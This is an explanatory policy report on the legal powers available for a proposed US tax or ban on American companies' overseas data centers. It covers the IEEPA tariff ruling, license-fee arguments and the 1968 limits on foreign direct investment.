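# Legal and policy tools for Trump's proposed tax or ban on US companies' overseas data centers

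## What Trump threatened and what legal questions it raises

A data center is a building full of servers that store data and run software, including software for training and using AI models. American technology companies own or rent many data centers outside the United States. On November 20, 2026, President Donald Trump said US companies that build data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". In the same remarks, he said he would not allow them to build there at all. He did not name a law that would let him do either.

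Trump might be able to use powers that Congress has given presidents, including emergency powers over foreign property, control over exports of advanced chips, and limited authority over tariffs, which are taxes that importers pay on goods entering the country. Congress could also raise the income tax on foreign profits or pass a new tax on construction abroad. A president can also pressure a company without a legal order. These tools differ in who has to act, which companies they reach, and whether they can be used to impose a tax or a ban.

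### The remarks

Trump spoke at a White House news conference, with Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of State Marco Rubio beside him, shortly after a trip to Asia that included a summit with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. The conference lasted nearly an hour and a half (Rosenberg, 2026, *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference*), and only part of it was about data centers.

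*Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026), an article on the technology site The Next Web, quotes the threat most fully. Trump first said, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." He then backed away from a ban, saying that "they can" build abroad but that the government would put "a tremendous tax on them" for doing so.

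Trump returned to the prohibition at another point in the briefing. Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026) quotes him as saying that data centers will not go abroad "because China will take all of them" and promising "tremendous penalties on companies that try and do it". Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026) quotes a slightly different sentence, about "our companies" building "outside of our country". He may have made the threat twice in different words. The difference would matter to anyone drafting a rule, since "companies" alone could include a foreign firm with American customers, while "our companies" could not.

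Trump had not consulted anyone about the idea before he announced it. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him calling it "a breaking story" and adding, "I haven't even said that to my people". He said he was telling them now and, according to Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026), remarked that many of them were in the room. This matters legally because several of the statutes that might support the threat require an agency to investigate or make findings before the president acts, and no agency can have done that work for a plan it had not heard of.

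Trump gave one example, a project in Finland. Mollman reports that Trump said his administration would not let it go ahead. Trump did not name the company, but Stan connects the remark to Google, which had announced in September that it would invest €13 billion across four data center sites in Finland. Trump had already objected to that plan the same month.

The White House posted its own account the same evening, *At Press Briefing, President Trump Touts Historic Wins for Americans* (2026). The title doesn't mention data centers, but Stan reports that the summary repeats Trump's remarks about them. Stan also reports that none of the White House's releases from that Friday sets out a policy. By the end of that day, then, the threat consisted of spoken remarks and an official summary of them. On Monday of the same week, by contrast, the Commerce Department had used an existing power when it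 moved to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to several Southeast Asian countries.

With so little to go on, news outlets disagreed about what Trump had proposed:

- Morales (2026), in *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*, written for Tom's Hardware, treated the idea as a ban, with the tax as a possible substitute. Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, published three days after the briefing, also has a ban in its headline.
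- Inquisitr read the remark the other way, as a tax and not a complete ban.
- WOKV's *The Latest* (2026) has both. Its headline is about blocking companies, and its summary is about taxing them.
- Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, for Axios, kept the ambiguity: Trump would block companies from building or tax them if they did.

Bragg's version seems the most faithful. Trump did say both things, and choosing one of them means discarding words he used.

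### The reasons he gave

The reasons for the proposal matter because some presidential powers depend on them. To use a national security law, the president must identify a security threat, and a wish to keep jobs at home is not usually enough. Congress can pass a tax without such a finding.

Trump gave both security and economic reasons. His line about China taking the data centers is about security, or at least rivalry. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them*, describes him as insisting that the most advanced AI must stay in American hands. Mollman also reports an argument about where the jobs should be, and Stan quotes him calling the earlier movement of chipmaking abroad "very destructive to our country", which is a point about industry as much as defense.

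It is also unclear what "take" means. China might gain control of American buildings, gain access to the computing power inside them, or win the business of hosting them. On access, Reuters reports that Chinese companies have got around the US ban on direct sales of the most advanced AI chips to China by renting computing capacity in countries that can legally import them. That is a reason to control who rents the servers, but a weaker reason to stop Google from building in Finland, a NATO member, where Google could control its own customer list. Bragg also noted that Trump seemed torn at the briefing between praising Xi and warning about China, and Stan reports that Trump announced he and Xi had agreed to work on "joint guard rails" for AI. A company challenging a security finding in court would probably cite those remarks.

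Data centers had become unpopular in the United States. Bragg, citing Ballotpedia, reports that voters favored limiting their development in 52 of 53 ballot measures across 13 states through November 2026. The country had about 4,000 data centers operating in December 2025 and almost 3,000 more planned or under construction. Trump urged communities to accept them and bargain for money. Closing off foreign sites would push more demand toward those communities, though how much more depends on whether the work could move.

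### Tax, ban and penalty

A tax charges money for an activity that remains lawful. If Congress taxed foreign data centers, Google could still build one in Finland and pay the tax. A ban would make building it unlawful, and paying would not change that. Google would have to stop, or get a license if the ban allowed for licenses. A penalty is the punishment for breaking a ban, usually a fine and sometimes prison, so the government cannot impose one until a law has forbidden the conduct.

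Taken literally, Trump's remarks are inconsistent, because companies that "can" build break no rule by building, leaving nothing to penalize. He may have used "penalties" loosely to mean the tax, which is how Reuters seems to have understood him. Or he may have meant a tax so high that no company would choose to pay it, which in practice would be almost the same as a ban.

Whether a charge is legally a tax or a penalty depends less on its label than on its size and whether the people who pay it have broken the law. In 1922 the Supreme Court struck down a federal charge of 10% of yearly net profits on companies that employed children. The Court held that the charge was a penalty, and that Congress had used it to control something it then had no power to control directly. In 2012 the Court upheld the payment that the Affordable Care Act required from people without health insurance. Congress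 had called that payment a penalty, but the Court treated it as a tax, partly because it was modest next to the price of insurance and partly because people who paid it had broken no law.

The 1922 objection would probably be weak for data centers abroad. The Constitution gives Congress direct power over commerce with foreign nations, so Congress would have little need to disguise a ban as a tax. But both cases concerned charges that Congress had enacted, so they don't support a president imposing one alone.

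A tax and a ban would also require different practical work. The Internal Revenue Service collects most federal taxes, usually well after the taxed event, and it needs a rate and a base, the amount to which the rate applies. IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026) pointed out that Trump gave no rate. He also gave no base, which could matter more. For example, a 10% charge on Google's whole €13 billion investment would come to €1.3 billion. A 10% charge on the yearly profit from the Finnish sites would very likely be much smaller in any one year, and Google would have some room to argue about which profits belong to Finland. A ban would need a definition of what companies may not do and an agency that can find out about a project before the money is spent.

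### Why the president needs a statute

Within hours of the briefing, Bragg raised the main legal difficulty, which is that the Constitution gives Congress the power to impose federal taxes. Trump had not said whether he would ask Congress for the tax or use existing executive powers against the companies. IBTimes UK asked the same question that evening. Reporters raised these doubts before the White House had published any text for a lawyer to analyze.

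Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to lay and collect taxes. A tax bill has to start in the House and pass both chambers. The president can then sign or veto it, but cannot enact a tax alone.

A ban also needs a legal basis. Outside the few powers that the Constitution gives presidents directly, a president needs statutory authority, which is a power that Congress has given the president or an agency in a law. The classic example is from 1952, when President Truman ordered the government to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither the Constitution nor any statute allowed the seizure, even in wartime.

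But Congress has passed many laws of this kind, some of them broad. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, lets the president restrict dealings involving foreign property after declaring a national emergency. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict or tax imports found to threaten national security. Each law covers only certain acts, and courts can hold a president to its wording. The Supreme Court did so in 2026 when it ruled against the tariffs that Trump had based on IEEPA.

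The shift in the middle of Trump's remarks matters because the powers presidents already hold over business abroad are mostly powers to forbid, block or license. He might therefore be able to impose a ban ("We're not going to allow") on his own. A tax ("They can, but") sounds milder, but he would most likely need Congress to impose it.

Democrats had won control of Congress in the midterm elections and would take over in January 2027. Rosenberg reports that Trump was ready to veto their bills but open to deals, and that he mentioned healthcare, immigration and tax incentives for film and television. Trump said he was already working with both parties on the film incentives, which is the ordinary way to change a tax. How the new majority would receive a data center tax is hard to predict. Members who want technology companies to pay more might like it, but those who had just won by campaigning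 against data centers would have reason to ask where the displaced projects would go.

### How US companies hold capacity abroad, and why

Trump talked about companies that "build" data centers abroad. Many companies use overseas data centers they did not build, so a rule based on that word would treat similar companies very differently.

The most direct arrangement is for a US company to own the data center, usually through a foreign subsidiary, which is a company it controls but that is organized under another country's law. The subsidiary buys the land, signs the electricity contract and owns the servers. Because the subsidiary is legally a separate, foreign company, a US rule must either cover it expressly or forbid the parent, which is subject to US law, to fund or direct it.

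A technology company can also lease space for its own servers from a developer that puts up the building and supplies power and cooling. The developer may be local or American. Reuters names Equinix and Digital Realty as major US developers that build and operate data centers abroad. If Digital Realty builds a data center in Europe and rents the space to a European bank, an American company has built overseas, but no American AI company is involved. If Google rents from a Finnish developer, an American AI company is using an overseas data center that a foreign company built.

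Finally, a company can rent computing power from a local operator who owns both the building and the chips. The American customer then has a service contract but no physical property in the country. A tax on construction would not cover this arrangement and would give companies a reason to switch to it.

Many companies could be affected. Inquisitr reports that Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta already run data centers overseas, and that Oracle has built them too. Trump did not specify whether existing buildings, or extensions to them, would count. It is also unclear whether he meant every kind of data center. Associated Press wrote of AI data centers, but in the quoted sentences Trump said only "data centers". The same building can be used to train AI models, store photographs and process card payments.

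Companies have practical reasons for building data centers near their customers, including shorter delays. Light travels through optical fiber at roughly 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip between Helsinki and a server in Virginia, about 7,000 kilometers away, takes at least 70 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters for email, but it is a problem for time-sensitive work such as payment processing, the example Reuters gives. Reuters also says that sending large volumes of data over long distances is expensive. Ina Fried of Axios, in a comment within Bragg's report, adds reliability and laws that require companies to process certain data inside a particular country or region.

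The effect of a tax would depend on which of these reasons applies. Training an AI model does not need to happen near the people who will use it, so a high enough tax might move that work to the United States. But a company that must keep a customer's data in Europe cannot do so from a data center in Texas, however high the tax. It can pay the tax, rent from another operator, or give up the customer. If American companies gave up many such customers, foreign operators would take the business. Some of those operators could be Chinese, which would run against the policy's aim of keeping data centers out of China's control.

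### What each tool has to answer

Google's Finnish plan is a useful test case because it is the project that best matches Trump's only example and because Finland is a friendly country, where a security argument is hardest to make. The outcome under any law that might be used against the plan depends mostly on four questions.

- Who has to act? The president might be able to sign an order alone, or an agency might first have to investigate and write a rule, or both houses of Congress might have to vote.
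- Whom does it reach? A measure might cover the US parent, the Finnish subsidiary, an American landlord or the supplier of the chips. It might also cover only new projects, which would leave existing sites alone and protect the companies that built early.
- How fast does it work? An order that takes effect before construction can stop a project. A tax that arrives three years later meets a finished building, and can only make the company regret it.
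- What could stop it? A court might find that the statute does not go that far, and Congress might refuse to pass a bill or might repeal a power. Companies could also defeat a measure without any lawsuit, by leasing what they had planned to own.

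## Why emergency powers cannot be used to impose the tax

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. Trump had used the law to impose tariffs in 2025 by declaring an emergency and signing the orders himself, without waiting for an agency investigation or a vote in Congress. An emergency order would otherwise be the fastest way for him to charge Google for building in Finland.

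A data center in Finland is not an import, so the decision does not cover it directly. But most of the Court's reasoning was about taxes in general and the wording of IEEPA as a whole, so it would almost certainly rule out a charge on construction too. The government's best response would be to ban construction and then sell licenses to build, an approach the majority never discussed in connection with IEEPA.

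### The tariffs and the statute

Before using IEEPA, a president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Trump declared an emergency over illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and put a 25% tariff on most Canadian and Mexican imports and a 10% tariff on most Chinese ones. He declared another emergency over trade deficits and put a tariff of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, with higher rates for dozens of countries. He changed the rates often, and the total on most Chinese goods reached 145% at one point.

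Two small businesses, including Learning Resources, sued in a federal district court in Washington. Five other small businesses and 12 states sued in the Court of International Trade, which hears tariff cases. Both groups won. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the trade court, agreed that the tariffs were unlawful, and the Supreme Court took up the two cases together.

Once an emergency is in place, the law lets the president "investigate", "block", "regulate", "direct", "compel", "nullify", "void", "prevent" or "prohibit" dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Supreme Court's list of these dealings includes acquiring, holding, using, transferring, importing and exporting such property, and transactions that involve it. The government based the tariffs on one of the nine verbs, "regulate", and one of their objects, "importation",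 which are 16 words apart in the law.

### Why regulating does not include taxing

Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the main opinion, began by saying that only Congress has the power to tax. A tariff is a tax because it raises revenue, which the Court called the defining feature of a tax. The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so it could win only if Congress had granted that power in IEEPA.

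IEEPA does not mention tariffs or duties (the usual legal term for tariffs), so the government relied on the word "regulate". The word is broad and covers controlling something or adjusting it by rule, but Roberts wrote that it does not ordinarily cover taxing. When Congress wants to give an agency both powers, it names both. Many federal laws let an agency regulate something, and the government could not name one in which that power included a power to tax. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission cannot tax stock trades, which Congress has told it to regulate.

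The Court accepted that governments often use taxes to change behavior, but it reasoned that a power to regulate an activity does not include a power to tax it as a way of regulating it. Trump wants the data center tax to influence where companies build, and under the Court's reasoning that purpose would not turn the tax into regulation. Roberts added that the government's reading would let a president tax exports as well as imports, and the Constitution forbids export taxes.

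Roberts next looked at the words around "regulate". Each of IEEPA's nine verbs lets the president do something to foreign actors, or to Americans doing business with them, such as blocking a shipment or forbidding a transaction. In 2001, for example, a president used the law to block imports of diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. Roberts wrote that none of the verbs includes a power to raise revenue.

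The government also argued that "regulate" falls between "compel" and "prohibit", and must therefore include milder measures such as tariffs. On this view, a president who can block a shipment can also charge for letting it in. The Court answered that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the other powers in IEEPA, because they take money from American importers for the Treasury. A tariff may be milder than an embargo, but it is still an exercise of the taxing power, which is not part of a power to prohibit.

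### What six justices agreed on, and what only three did

All the reasoning above had six votes. Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, and for that he had only three.

| Position | Justices |
|---|---|
| Taxing belongs to Congress, and "regulate" in IEEPA does not include it | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson |
| The major questions doctrine also rules out the tariffs | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett |
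| Ordinary reading is enough, without the doctrine | Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson |
| IEEPA does authorize tariffs | Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito |

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require the executive branch to point to clear authorization from Congress, not vague wording, when it claims a power of great economic or political consequence. In 2023, for instance, the Supreme Court refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules as a power to cancel $430 billion of student debt.

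Roberts thought the major questions doctrine applied especially strongly to taxing. When Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and sets limits. One law caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days, and others require an investigation first. No earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the law's roughly half-century history. The government itself had stressed the tariffs' large effects, citing projections that they would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. The government asked for exceptions to the doctrine for emergencies and foreign affairs, and Roberts rejected both.

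Justice Elena Kagan thought all this unnecessary. She combined IEEPA's nine verbs with its eleven objects, from "acquisition" to "transactions", and got 99 actions that a president may take. If "regulate importation" covered tariffs, it would be the only one of the 99 that raised revenue. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined Kagan, also looked at the congressional committee reports from the law's drafting. The 1977 Senate report described a power "to control or freeze property transactions where a foreign interest is involved" and did not mention taxing them.

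Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett accepted the doctrine but disagreed about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's powers by requiring a clear statement. Barrett sees it as part of reading words in context, so less explicit clues could sometimes be enough, but she found none in IEEPA.

### The case for the tariffs

Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the main dissent, and his best evidence was historical. In 1971 President Nixon put a 10% tariff on almost all imports. When importers sued, his administration defended the tariff under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let the president "regulate" importation. An appeals court upheld the tariff in 1975. Two years later Congress drew on that act to write IEEPA and kept the same wording. Kavanaugh asked why Congress would have done that if it wanted to exclude tariffs.

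Kavanaugh also relied on a 1976 case, *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin*. President Ford had charged license fees on imported oil under Section 232, which lets the president "adjust" imports. The Supreme Court upheld the fees unanimously, although the passage Ford used mentions neither tariffs nor fees. Kavanaugh saw no real difference between adjusting imports and regulating them.

Kavanaugh also appealed to common sense, writing that the majority's reading would let a president block every import from China but not charge a $1 tariff.

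Roberts replied that one decision by a specialized appeals court had not settled the meaning of "regulate", so Congress could not be assumed to have adopted that court's reading in 1977. He distinguished the Ford case because Section 232 lets the president take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports, and a nearby passage refers to duties. IEEPA has neither feature. His reply about Nixon is not fully convincing, since members of Congress plainly knew about Nixon's tariff, which the House report on IEEPA mentions. But they could know about a disputed use of a power without approving it, and the same report criticized presidents for turning the old law into something quite different from what Congress had envisioned.

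### A charge on building abroad

An order taxing Google's Finnish sites would have to rely on words in IEEPA's list other than "importation". Google would be acquiring and using land in Finland and making contracts with Finnish companies. Foreigners would have an interest in much of that property, so the government would claim a power to "regulate" its "acquisition" or "use", or "transactions" involving it. The Court said it was deciding only whether the power to regulate importation includes tariffs, so strictly speaking it left open whether the power to regulate these other activities includes a tax.

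The Supreme Court's reasoning leaves little room to use IEEPA to tax the acquisition of foreign property. The government would be relying on the same verb, "regulate," and little of what the Court said about that word depended on imports. Its securities example, for instance, has nothing to do with trade. Six justices also wrote that "none of IEEPA's authorities" includes a power to raise revenue, which covers every power on the statute's list. A government lawyer could argue that this sentence was unnecessary to the result, but a lower court would very likely follow it anyway. Otherwise, it would have to hold that "regulate" excludes taxing when applied to imports but includes it when applied to foreign property. Justice Kagan also counted 98 actions besides regulating imports that she said raise no revenue, and regulating the acquisition of foreign property is one of them.

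The charge would also be a tax in the Court's sense because it would raise revenue. Google, for example, might have to pay the Treasury 10% of its construction spending. This would be an excise tax, a tax on a particular act, transaction or product, and the Constitution gives Congress the power over excises in the same clause as the power over duties.

The government would have less history to rely on than it had for tariffs. It could not cite the Nixon or Ford measures directly, because both were charges on imports. Kavanaugh's reasoning might also count against the tax. He faulted the majority for reading "regulate" in isolation rather than as part of the phrase "regulate importation", which he thought had long included tariffs, and "regulate acquisition" has no such history. Justice Clarence Thomas, in a separate dissent, also relied on the history of import duties, which early Congresses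 often let presidents set. The three dissenters therefore might not all support a construction tax, although they could still use Kavanaugh's $1 argument.

The major questions doctrine adds less here, because the sums are uncertain. Roberts's examples of major questions included a case about nearly $50 billion. At 10%, Google would pay far less, €1.3 billion, and nobody can estimate the total for all companies without a rate and a base. But the reasoning that six justices joined does not depend on the size of the tax, so even a 1% charge would fail under it.

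Charging Google's Finnish subsidiary instead of its parent probably wouldn't avoid the problem. The Court had objected that tariffs fall directly on domestic importers, so a charge on a foreign company might look more like a sanction, which is what presidents usually use IEEPA for. But sanctions normally freeze property without transferring it to the government. Jackson pointed out that a 1941 law had let the government take ownership of foreign property, and that Congress left this power out when it wrote IEEPA in 1977. Congress restored a version of it in 2001, but only for armed hostilities and attacks on the United States. Money that a Finnish subsidiary had to pay into the Treasury would still be revenue, and in practice it would be Google's money.

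### Selling licenses to build

The more serious counterargument is that Trump could ban overseas data centers and then charge companies for exemptions. IEEPA lets presidents prohibit many dealings in foreign property, and it authorizes them to act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Trump could lawfully forbid American companies to build data centers abroad. He could then offer Google a license in return for a payment equal to 10% of its investment. The government would say that this was not a tax, because Google was buying permission to do something otherwise illegal.

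Kavanaugh made this point about imports in a footnote, writing that a business may have to pay for a license and that the fee can be equivalent to a tariff. Roberts did not respond to the footnote.

The idea also has older support. During the Civil War, President Lincoln let traders buy cotton from the Confederate states if they paid a fee. Cotton dealers later argued that the fee was a tax Congress had never approved. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1875, reasoning that the government could have banned the trade entirely, so it could attach conditions to it. That reasoning would fit a construction license well.

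But the Lincoln case concerned a war, and in *Learning Resources* the majority refused to apply such precedents in peacetime. The Ford case upheld license fees in peacetime, but the majority called that case's holding limited and declined to extend it to IEEPA. IEEPA mentions licenses but does not mention charging for them.

The size of the fee would matter too. In a 1974 case about fees the Federal Communications Commission charged cable companies, the Supreme Court read the underlying law as allowing a charge only for the value of the service to the company, partly because a broader reading might have given the agency a power to tax. On that approach, a modest charge for processing Google's application might survive, but a charge of €1.3 billion bears no relation to the work involved.

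The biggest difficulty with the argument is that it would let a president get around the tariff ruling. If a president could ban an activity and sell exemptions at any price, Trump could ban imports from China and sell licenses at 10% of the goods' value, which would restore the same tariff under another name. It is hard to believe that six justices left that route open by not replying to a footnote.

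Before the decision, *Tariffs, Embargoes, and License Fees* (2025), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy law blog, quoted Peter Harrell and Jennifer Hillman on the comparison between tariffs and embargoes. They thought it was one of the government's most intuitively appealing arguments, but concluded that IEEPA allows tariffs neither as a lesser form of embargo nor as a license fee. The majority's "kind, not degree" passage later rejected the embargo argument outright. The license argument probably fails for the same reason, though no court has yet had to decide whether it could support a charge on building abroad.

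### After the ruling

Harrell (2026), in *Are Trump’s “Fallback” Tariffs Legal?*, described Trump turning to other statutes within days of the loss to recreate the tariffs. One set of replacement tariffs used a law on balance-of-payments deficits, but the Court of International Trade ruled against those too. *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told*, from the legal news service Law360, covers two businesses' effort to preserve that ruling on appeal.

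Kavanaugh had predicted the switch. He wrote that the president had in essence "checked the wrong statutory box", and he listed five other provisions that might support most of the tariffs. All five allow charges on imports, but none provides for a tax on an American company's construction abroad. If Trump lost in court over data centers, he would therefore have fewer alternatives than he had in February.

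The tariff refunds give some idea of what would happen to a company that paid the tax. The government owed importers $166 billion. *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that it had returned more than $115 billion by August through an online system run by the customs agency. Thousands of importers were still waiting in November, some because of technical errors and others because they lacked lawyers or the right paperwork.

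The remaining dispute is mostly about companies that never sued. In March, Judge Richard Eaton of the Court of International Trade ruled that everyone who had paid the tariffs was entitled to a refund, and he ordered universal refunds the following month. The administration appealed, citing a Supreme Court decision limiting blanket injunctions to argue that Eaton had exceeded his authority (Anderson, 2026, *Trump administration invokes birthright citizenship Supreme Court case in appeal*). The government later repeated the objection (Law360, *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*). Businesses replied that the trade court has nationwide authority over these matters (Law360, *Cos. Say Trade Court Can Issue Nationwide Tariff Refunds*).

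A separate class action may avoid the problem. Eaton's court certified it on October 8, and it covers more than 330,000 importers. Their lawyers have asked for automatic refunds with interest, and the government has until December 9 to respond, according to Rogelberg.

Google would have little need of a class action because few companies build data centers abroad, and most can pay for their own lawsuits. They would still have to sue promptly. The trade lawyer Finkelstein warned in October, in *Why Importers Should Assess IEEPA Refund Claims Now*, that importers who wait for instructions from the customs agency or the courts could miss the deadlines for some claims. A construction tax would have different deadlines, but waiting would carry a similar risk.

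A company challenging the charge would also have to choose the right court. The Supreme Court agreed with Learning Resources about IEEPA but ordered its lawsuit dismissed, because only the trade court could hear a challenge to those tariffs. A charge on construction would not change the tariff schedule, so a challenge would probably belong in an ordinary district court, or in the Court of Federal Claims if the company had already paid and wanted a refund. The government might try to delay a district court suit with a law that generally stops people from challenging a tax before they pay it. To use that law, it would have to call the charge a tax, which it would need to deny to defend the charge under IEEPA.

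The tariffs began in February 2025, and the Supreme Court struck them down a year later. A company that paid a construction charge would probably get its money back, but it could wait at least that long. A refund would not help a company that had canceled its project to avoid the charge.

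## The 1968 limits on American companies' investment abroad

The ruling against Trump's tariffs was about raising money, and it left in place the president's emergency power to prohibit dealings abroad. On January 1, 1968, President Lyndon Johnson used an older version of that power to order limits on how much American companies could invest in their own foreign businesses. Presidents have often cut off trade with hostile countries, but Johnson's limits were strictest for allies such as France and West Germany. Congress never voted on the limits, which lasted six years.

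President Johnson's 1968 order is the closest precedent for a presidential limit on building data centers abroad. But he was trying to keep dollars in the United States, and he let companies build overseas with money they borrowed abroad.

### The dollar problem

In the 1960s the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce. When Americans spent, lent and invested more abroad than they earned there, the country ran a balance-of-payments deficit. Dollars piled up in foreign hands, and foreign central banks could turn them in for gold. A company that sent dollars to Europe to pay for a factory added to the deficit.

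In *Statement by the President Outlining a Program of Action*, issued on the day of the order, Johnson said the country had run balance-of-payments deficits in 17 of the previous 18 years. The deficit had fallen from $3.9 billion in 1960 to $1.3 billion in 1965. Then the costs of the Vietnam War rose and Britain devalued the pound, and Johnson expected a 1967 deficit of $3.5 billion to $4 billion.

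Johnson had first tried a voluntary program. In February 1965 he told his Commerce and Treasury secretaries to enlist business leaders in a campaign to limit direct investment, meaning investment in a foreign business that the investor owns or has a large stake in. The Commerce Secretary asked each chief executive to improve the company's own balance of payments and, for 1966, to set a target for direct investment, the New York Fed reported. In December 1965 Johnson wrote in his *Letter to Secretary Fowler Approving the Recommendations of the Cabinet Committee* (1965) that the program "has worked". Two years later he thanked the companies for cooperating but said that no voluntary program could achieve the savings he now needed. He wanted limits on direct investment alone to cut the balance-of-payments deficit by at least $1 billion in 1968.

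### An emergency left over from Korea

Johnson relied on section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress later used as the model for IEEPA. Congress passed the act in 1917 for use in the First World War. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt cited it to close the nation's banks, and within days Congress amended section 5(b) so that presidents could also use its wartime economic powers in peacetime, during any "period of national emergency declared by the President."

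In *Executive Order 11387*, Johnson (1968) cited an existing national emergency instead of declaring a new one. President Truman had proclaimed it on December 16, 1950, after China entered the Korean War. The fighting had stopped in 1953, but no president had ended the emergency.

Lawyers doubted that the 1968 payments deficit had much to do with the emergency Truman had declared over Korea. *The Foreign Direct Investment Regulations, 1973* (1973), an article in the San Diego Law Review, called the reliance on that emergency "patently questionable". It cited Garson and Miller's *The Foreign Direct Investment Regulations* (1970) among earlier works that had raised the problem. It argued that Congress had given presidents this power to respond to a declared emergency, not to regulate commerce unrelated to it. The government could reasonably answer that section 5(b) required a declared emergency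 but did not expressly require the president's measures to address its original cause.

### The ceilings

The order covered anyone subject to US jurisdiction who owned at least 10% of a foreign business. It prohibited these investors from transferring capital abroad "except as expressly authorized by the Secretary of Commerce". Legally, the program was a general ban, and nearly all its detailed rules set out what was permitted. The order also let the secretary require companies to bring foreign earnings home. Banks came under a separate Federal Reserve program.

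The Commerce Department set up an Office of Foreign Direct Investments to run the system. Its regulations sorted countries into three groups, called Schedules A, B and C. Each company had a yearly ceiling on its investment in each group, based on what it had invested there in 1965 and 1966. The last column below shows the ceilings for a company that had invested an average of $20 million a year in each group.

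| Group | Countries | Ceiling, as a share of the company's 1965–66 average | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Less developed countries | 110% | $22 million |
| B | Britain, Japan, Australia, oil producers and some others | 65% | $13 million |
| C | Most of continental Western Europe and other developed countries | No new capital; reinvested profits up to 35% | At most $7 million |

Finland was an exception in Western Europe. The strictest limits did not apply to Finland or Greece, according to *Restricting Private Direct Investment Abroad to Narrow the Balance-of-Payments Deficit* (Piquet, 1968), a Library of Congress report written a week after the order. A newspaper report of January 4, 1968, now in the archive Papers Past, also did not list Finland among the group B countries, so it was probably in group A, where American companies could invest more than before.

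The regulations counted two things as direct investment: new capital that a company sent to its foreign businesses, minus any capital they sent back, and the company's share of profits that its foreign subsidiaries kept instead of paying out as dividends. Counting those profits stopped companies from freely using them to expand, but it also restricted money that had never left the United States. Ellicott (1969), a Washington lawyer who sat on the office's advisory committee, questioned in *United States Controls on Foreign Direct Investment* whether that was necessary or wise.

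In group C, 35% was only an upper limit. The text reprinted in the State Department's *Proposed Amendments to Foreign Direct Investment Program* (1968) capped reinvested profits at the lower of two amounts. Suppose the company in the table earned $12 million in Western Europe in 1968. The first amount is 35% of its $20 million average, or $7 million. The second is its 1968 profits multiplied by the share of profits it reinvested there from 1964 to 1966. If it reinvested $15 million of the $30 million it earned in those years, that share is half, and the second amount is $6 million. The company could therefore leave $6 million in Western Europe, but it had to bring the other $6 million home and could send no new capital from the United States.

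### Building with borrowed money

Suppose the same company wanted to build a $26 million factory in France. It could use the $6 million in profits and borrow the other $20 million from a French bank. The regulations subtracted foreign loans of at least 12 months from the capital a company had transferred, so sending the $20 million to its French subsidiary would count as zero. The subsidiary could also borrow the money itself with a guarantee from its American parent. The guarantee did not count unless the parent had to pay.

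The factory would be the same size as one the company paid for in dollars. Ellicott wrote that a company could invest abroad "in any amount and in any form" as long as it matched the investment with long-term foreign loans. The loans postponed part of the problem, because repaying one counted as a new transfer of capital. A company that wanted advance permission to repay had to certify that it expected to stay within its limits for seven years.

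Companies could also ask the office for permission to exceed their ceilings. It processed 1,259 applications in 1968 and completely denied only 98, or about 8%. Many of the permissions covered commitments that companies had made before the order. By May, the State Department was telling embassies that companies would get permission only if they financed the excess from foreign sources during 1968, unless circumstances were exceptional. The office raised a separate allowance for small investors from $100,000 a year to $200,000 during 1968 and to $1 million in 1969. By 1969 it also allowed unlimited investment in Canada.

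Violations could bring severe criminal punishment, but the office said it would rely on settlements and administrative orders, under which a company could lose its permission to invest or have to give up some of its foreign holdings. Most investors had to file quarterly reports, but the office measured compliance over a full year because companies could not predict their profits or borrowing much before the year ended. The office would therefore have had difficulty stopping a particular building project before work began.

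If Trump copied these rules, they would do little to keep Google's data centers out of Finland. Google could borrow euros to build them, or rent space from a Finnish developer, since the rules did not treat rent as a transfer of capital. Selling servers to its Finnish subsidiary on credit would have counted as a transfer, but licensing software to it usually would not. To keep the data centers out, Trump would have to prohibit Google from building or using them, whoever supplied the money.

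### What happened to investment

The program's first target was to cut the outflow of direct investment by $1 billion from its 1967 level of $3.7 billion, and Ellicott reports that the outflow fell by more than $2 billion. But the US trade surplus shrank from $3.5 billion to $90 million in the same year, which more than canceled the gain.

Companies could send fewer dollars abroad without building less. Ellicott thought foreign loans had let almost all businesses continue the investments they had planned for 1968, and that this was one reason they tolerated the controls.

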